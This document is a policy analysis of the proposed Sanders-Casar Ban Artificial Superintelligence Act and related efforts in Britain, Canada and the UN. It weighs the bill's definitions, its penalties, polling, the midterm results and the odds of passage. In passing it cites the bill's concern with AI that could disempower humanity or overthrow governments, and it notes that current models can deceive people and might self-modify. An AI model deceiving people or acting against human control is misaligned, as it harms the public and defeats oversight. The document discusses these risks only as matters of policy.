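Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence after their early summary. That summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Critics could have argued that the best models of 2026 already met this definition. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions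 also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

Even the narrower definition would ban systems that fall well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. An AI slightly better than people in 60% of domains would be illegal, even if it were hopeless in the rest. Regulators would have to decide what counts as a domain and whether to compare the AI with an average adult or a leading expert. The part about disempowering humanity is also difficult to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer it from weaker evidence.

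The bill's ban would be permanent unless a later Congress repealed it. The bill is therefore stricter than FLI's 2025 statement, which sets conditions for lifting its prohibition.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This is ten times MIRI's proposed limit. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model publicly. So for AI below the level of superintelligence, the bill is closer to licensing than to a halt, and companies could eventually train more powerful models than today's.

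Much would depend on who ran the department. A president who disliked the pause could appoint officials willing to write weak rules quickly, while one who supported it could make the temporary pause last for years by leaving posts empty.

Casar said the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Current models can already deceive people, so a strict reading could affect companies long before anyone neared superintelligence. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign that officials would watch for.

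People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. An article in Persuasion had advocated the same combination of a ban at home and a policy of preventing superintelligence abroad. The sponsors' short summaries of the bill don't mention inspections in other countries, sanctions or military force. The president would still have to negotiate any treaty, since Congress can't do so itself.

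The ban would bind American companies even if no other country agreed to it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry decides for itself how much risk to take, which is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves but doesn't address foreign competition.

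Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after the November elections (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so this one will almost certainly expire in early January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets that month.

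The bill has some support inside the industry. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for the same ban and pause after the elections. Other safety campaigners have been less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, so support for a treaty with China evidently does not guarantee support for a ban that starts in one country.

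### Britain, Canada and the United Nations

The British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, five days after Sanders and Casar announced theirs. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time. They are more useful for getting an idea discussed and finding out who supports it.

Banning superintelligence has some establishment backing in Britain. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, a former defence secretary writes that he used to consider nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity and now wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence. More than 100 MPs and peers had backed ControlAI's campaign by December 2025, but the statement they supported asked for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, so they can't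 all be counted as votes for Sobel's bill. Campaigners are also trying to win over Canadian politicians, though neither Canada nor Britain could stop the leading American and Chinese companies by legislating at home.

The United Nations has discussed AI without moving towards a halt. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can limit what companies build. The next month, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, no such agreement appears close.

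When the General Assembly met again in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the next day. A large majority of the assembly could still pass a resolution in favour of a halt, but it would not be binding, and it would do little to reassure China if the United States opposed it.

### What pollsters have asked

FLI published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement, taken between 29 September and 5 October. In it, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured continuing with fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions and people who never would. The question also made agreement easy, since few people want a company to build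 something dangerous before knowing how to control it.

YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, while 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. More than a quarter of the sample therefore supported the safety law but not the ban. Campaign groups paid for both polls and chose what to ask, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

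Gallup came closer to asking about trade-offs. In a survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Slower development is a smaller sacrifice than having no stronger models for decades.

More recently, pollsters have asked about fear of AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans told Politico's pollsters there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. That share is remarkable, but "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and neither answer implies a particular policy.

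None of these results tells us whether people would support a treaty with inspections, large economic costs or the use of force. A useful question would describe all three:

> Suppose the United States and China both agreed to stop building more powerful AI for at least twenty years. Chinese inspectors could enter American data centres, new medical discoveries might take longer, and the United States might have to attack a country that refused to stop. Would you support or oppose this agreement?

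Pollsters could ask half of a sample about this and the other half only about a ban. The difference between their answers would show how much current support depends on leaving out the unpleasant details.

### The November midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were major factors in their choice of candidate, and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

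The exit poll shows that AI mattered to voters, but not what they wanted done about it. It combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Voters who worried about higher electricity bills, feared losing their jobs or wanted to beat China could all have given the same answer.

Local votes give clearer evidence of support for restricting data centres. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict them, whereas Landes gives about 33 out of roughly 45. But Landes says the main complaints were about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and warns against treating these votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. Gallup similarly found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their own area, but people can object to a data centre nearby and still want to use AI.

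These local campaigns could still help advocates of a halt. They slow the construction of the large sites that the biggest training runs need, and Axios notes that they have brought Sanders together with Steve Bannon. The alliance might not survive a proposal to admit Chinese inspectors, because people who dislike a data centre in their town do not necessarily support letting a foreign government inspect it.

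Democratic control makes hearings on the bill much more likely, but the party has not decided how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, although some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen to remain Democratic leader. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one.

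### Opposition from Trump and the industry

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. He has rolled back Biden-era AI policies and tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). His main safety measure before September was a June order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release.

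Sanders nonetheless thinks Trump may be persuadable. He told McQue that Trump "is not stupid" and "changes his mind every day." Trump doesn't reject every international rule, which gives this hope a little support. At the UN in 2025 he promised to lead an effort to enforce the treaty against biological weapons. But a president who changes his mind easily could also abandon an agreement meant to last decades. In 2019 Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it.

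The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, called the bill a "profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that better AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). His argument is strongest against the permanent ban, because Sanders and Casar would let approved companies continue with less capable systems. Casar himself says he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

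In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in promised funding, to support candidates who favour light regulation. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want safeguards. The industry is divided over rules, but even the companies that now ask for a slower pace have not endorsed a permanent ban, and their investors are counting on much more capable AI.

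### Rules, a ban and a treaty

Safety rules have support in both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. More than two dozen House members have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose stated aim is to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. That aim fits pacing or licensing much better than a halt.

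Broad agreement that AI needs rules has produced little law. In September 2025, US senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would fine companies at least $1 million a day for violations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors from only two states and shows no progress since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is now reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes.

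| | Public support | Political support | Votes needed in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Large majorities | Members of both parties, who disagree on details | A House majority and usually 60 senators |
| National ban | Majorities in some polls | Mainly a few progressives in the United States and individual MPs in Britain | The same |
| Enforced treaty | Unknown once the costs are included | A few politicians, who haven't agreed on terms | 67 senators |

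Trump could veto either kind of law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat supported the Sanders-Casar bill, it would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. If a quarter of Democratic senators opposed it, it would need 25 of the 44 Republican senators.

A treaty also needs a president willing to negotiate it and the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Trump or a successor could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, which would be faster, but the next president could abandon it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement that way and has withdrawn from it twice.

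Chip restrictions are the AI policy most likely to pass soon, but they may make a treaty harder to get. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Some of these controls could help supporters of a halt, who want to know where chips are, but a permanent ban on sales would conflict with the easier access to chips that MIRI's draft offers China. Representative Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". This is the closest a prominent American politician has come to endorsing verification, but he has not said that the inspectors should enforce a halt.

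### Votes and commitments to watch

When Sanders reintroduces his bill, the number of Republican cosponsors will matter more than the number of Democratic ones. Ten Republican cosponsors would suggest that the alliance over data centres extends to superintelligence. A committee hearing would be weak evidence of support, because Democrats will control the agenda. A committee vote to send the bill to the full Senate would be stronger evidence, particularly if the committee kept the ban instead of replacing it with reporting requirements.

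Congress could also pay for preparations without deciding on a halt. A few hundred million dollars for chip tracking, sensor tests and inspector training would be small compared with the defence budget, and Trump might accept it as a way to catch Chinese cheating. It would be real progress towards a halt because the equipment would have to work in American data centres too, and American companies would have to let people test it there.

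In Britain, the sign of support to look for is a government bill or a promise of parliamentary time for Sobel's bill. Support from the Netherlands or South Korea would affect the race more directly because of their chip industries. Either government could promise to withhold exports from any country that refused a halt, and say what it would do if Washington retaliated.

The Senate could pass a resolution asking the president to negotiate a mutual halt with China, with inspections in both countries. The resolution would not bind him, but 67 votes in favour would show Beijing that the Senate might ratify the resulting treaty. Voters could also ask the 2028 presidential candidates whether they would admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres and which training runs they would stop first.
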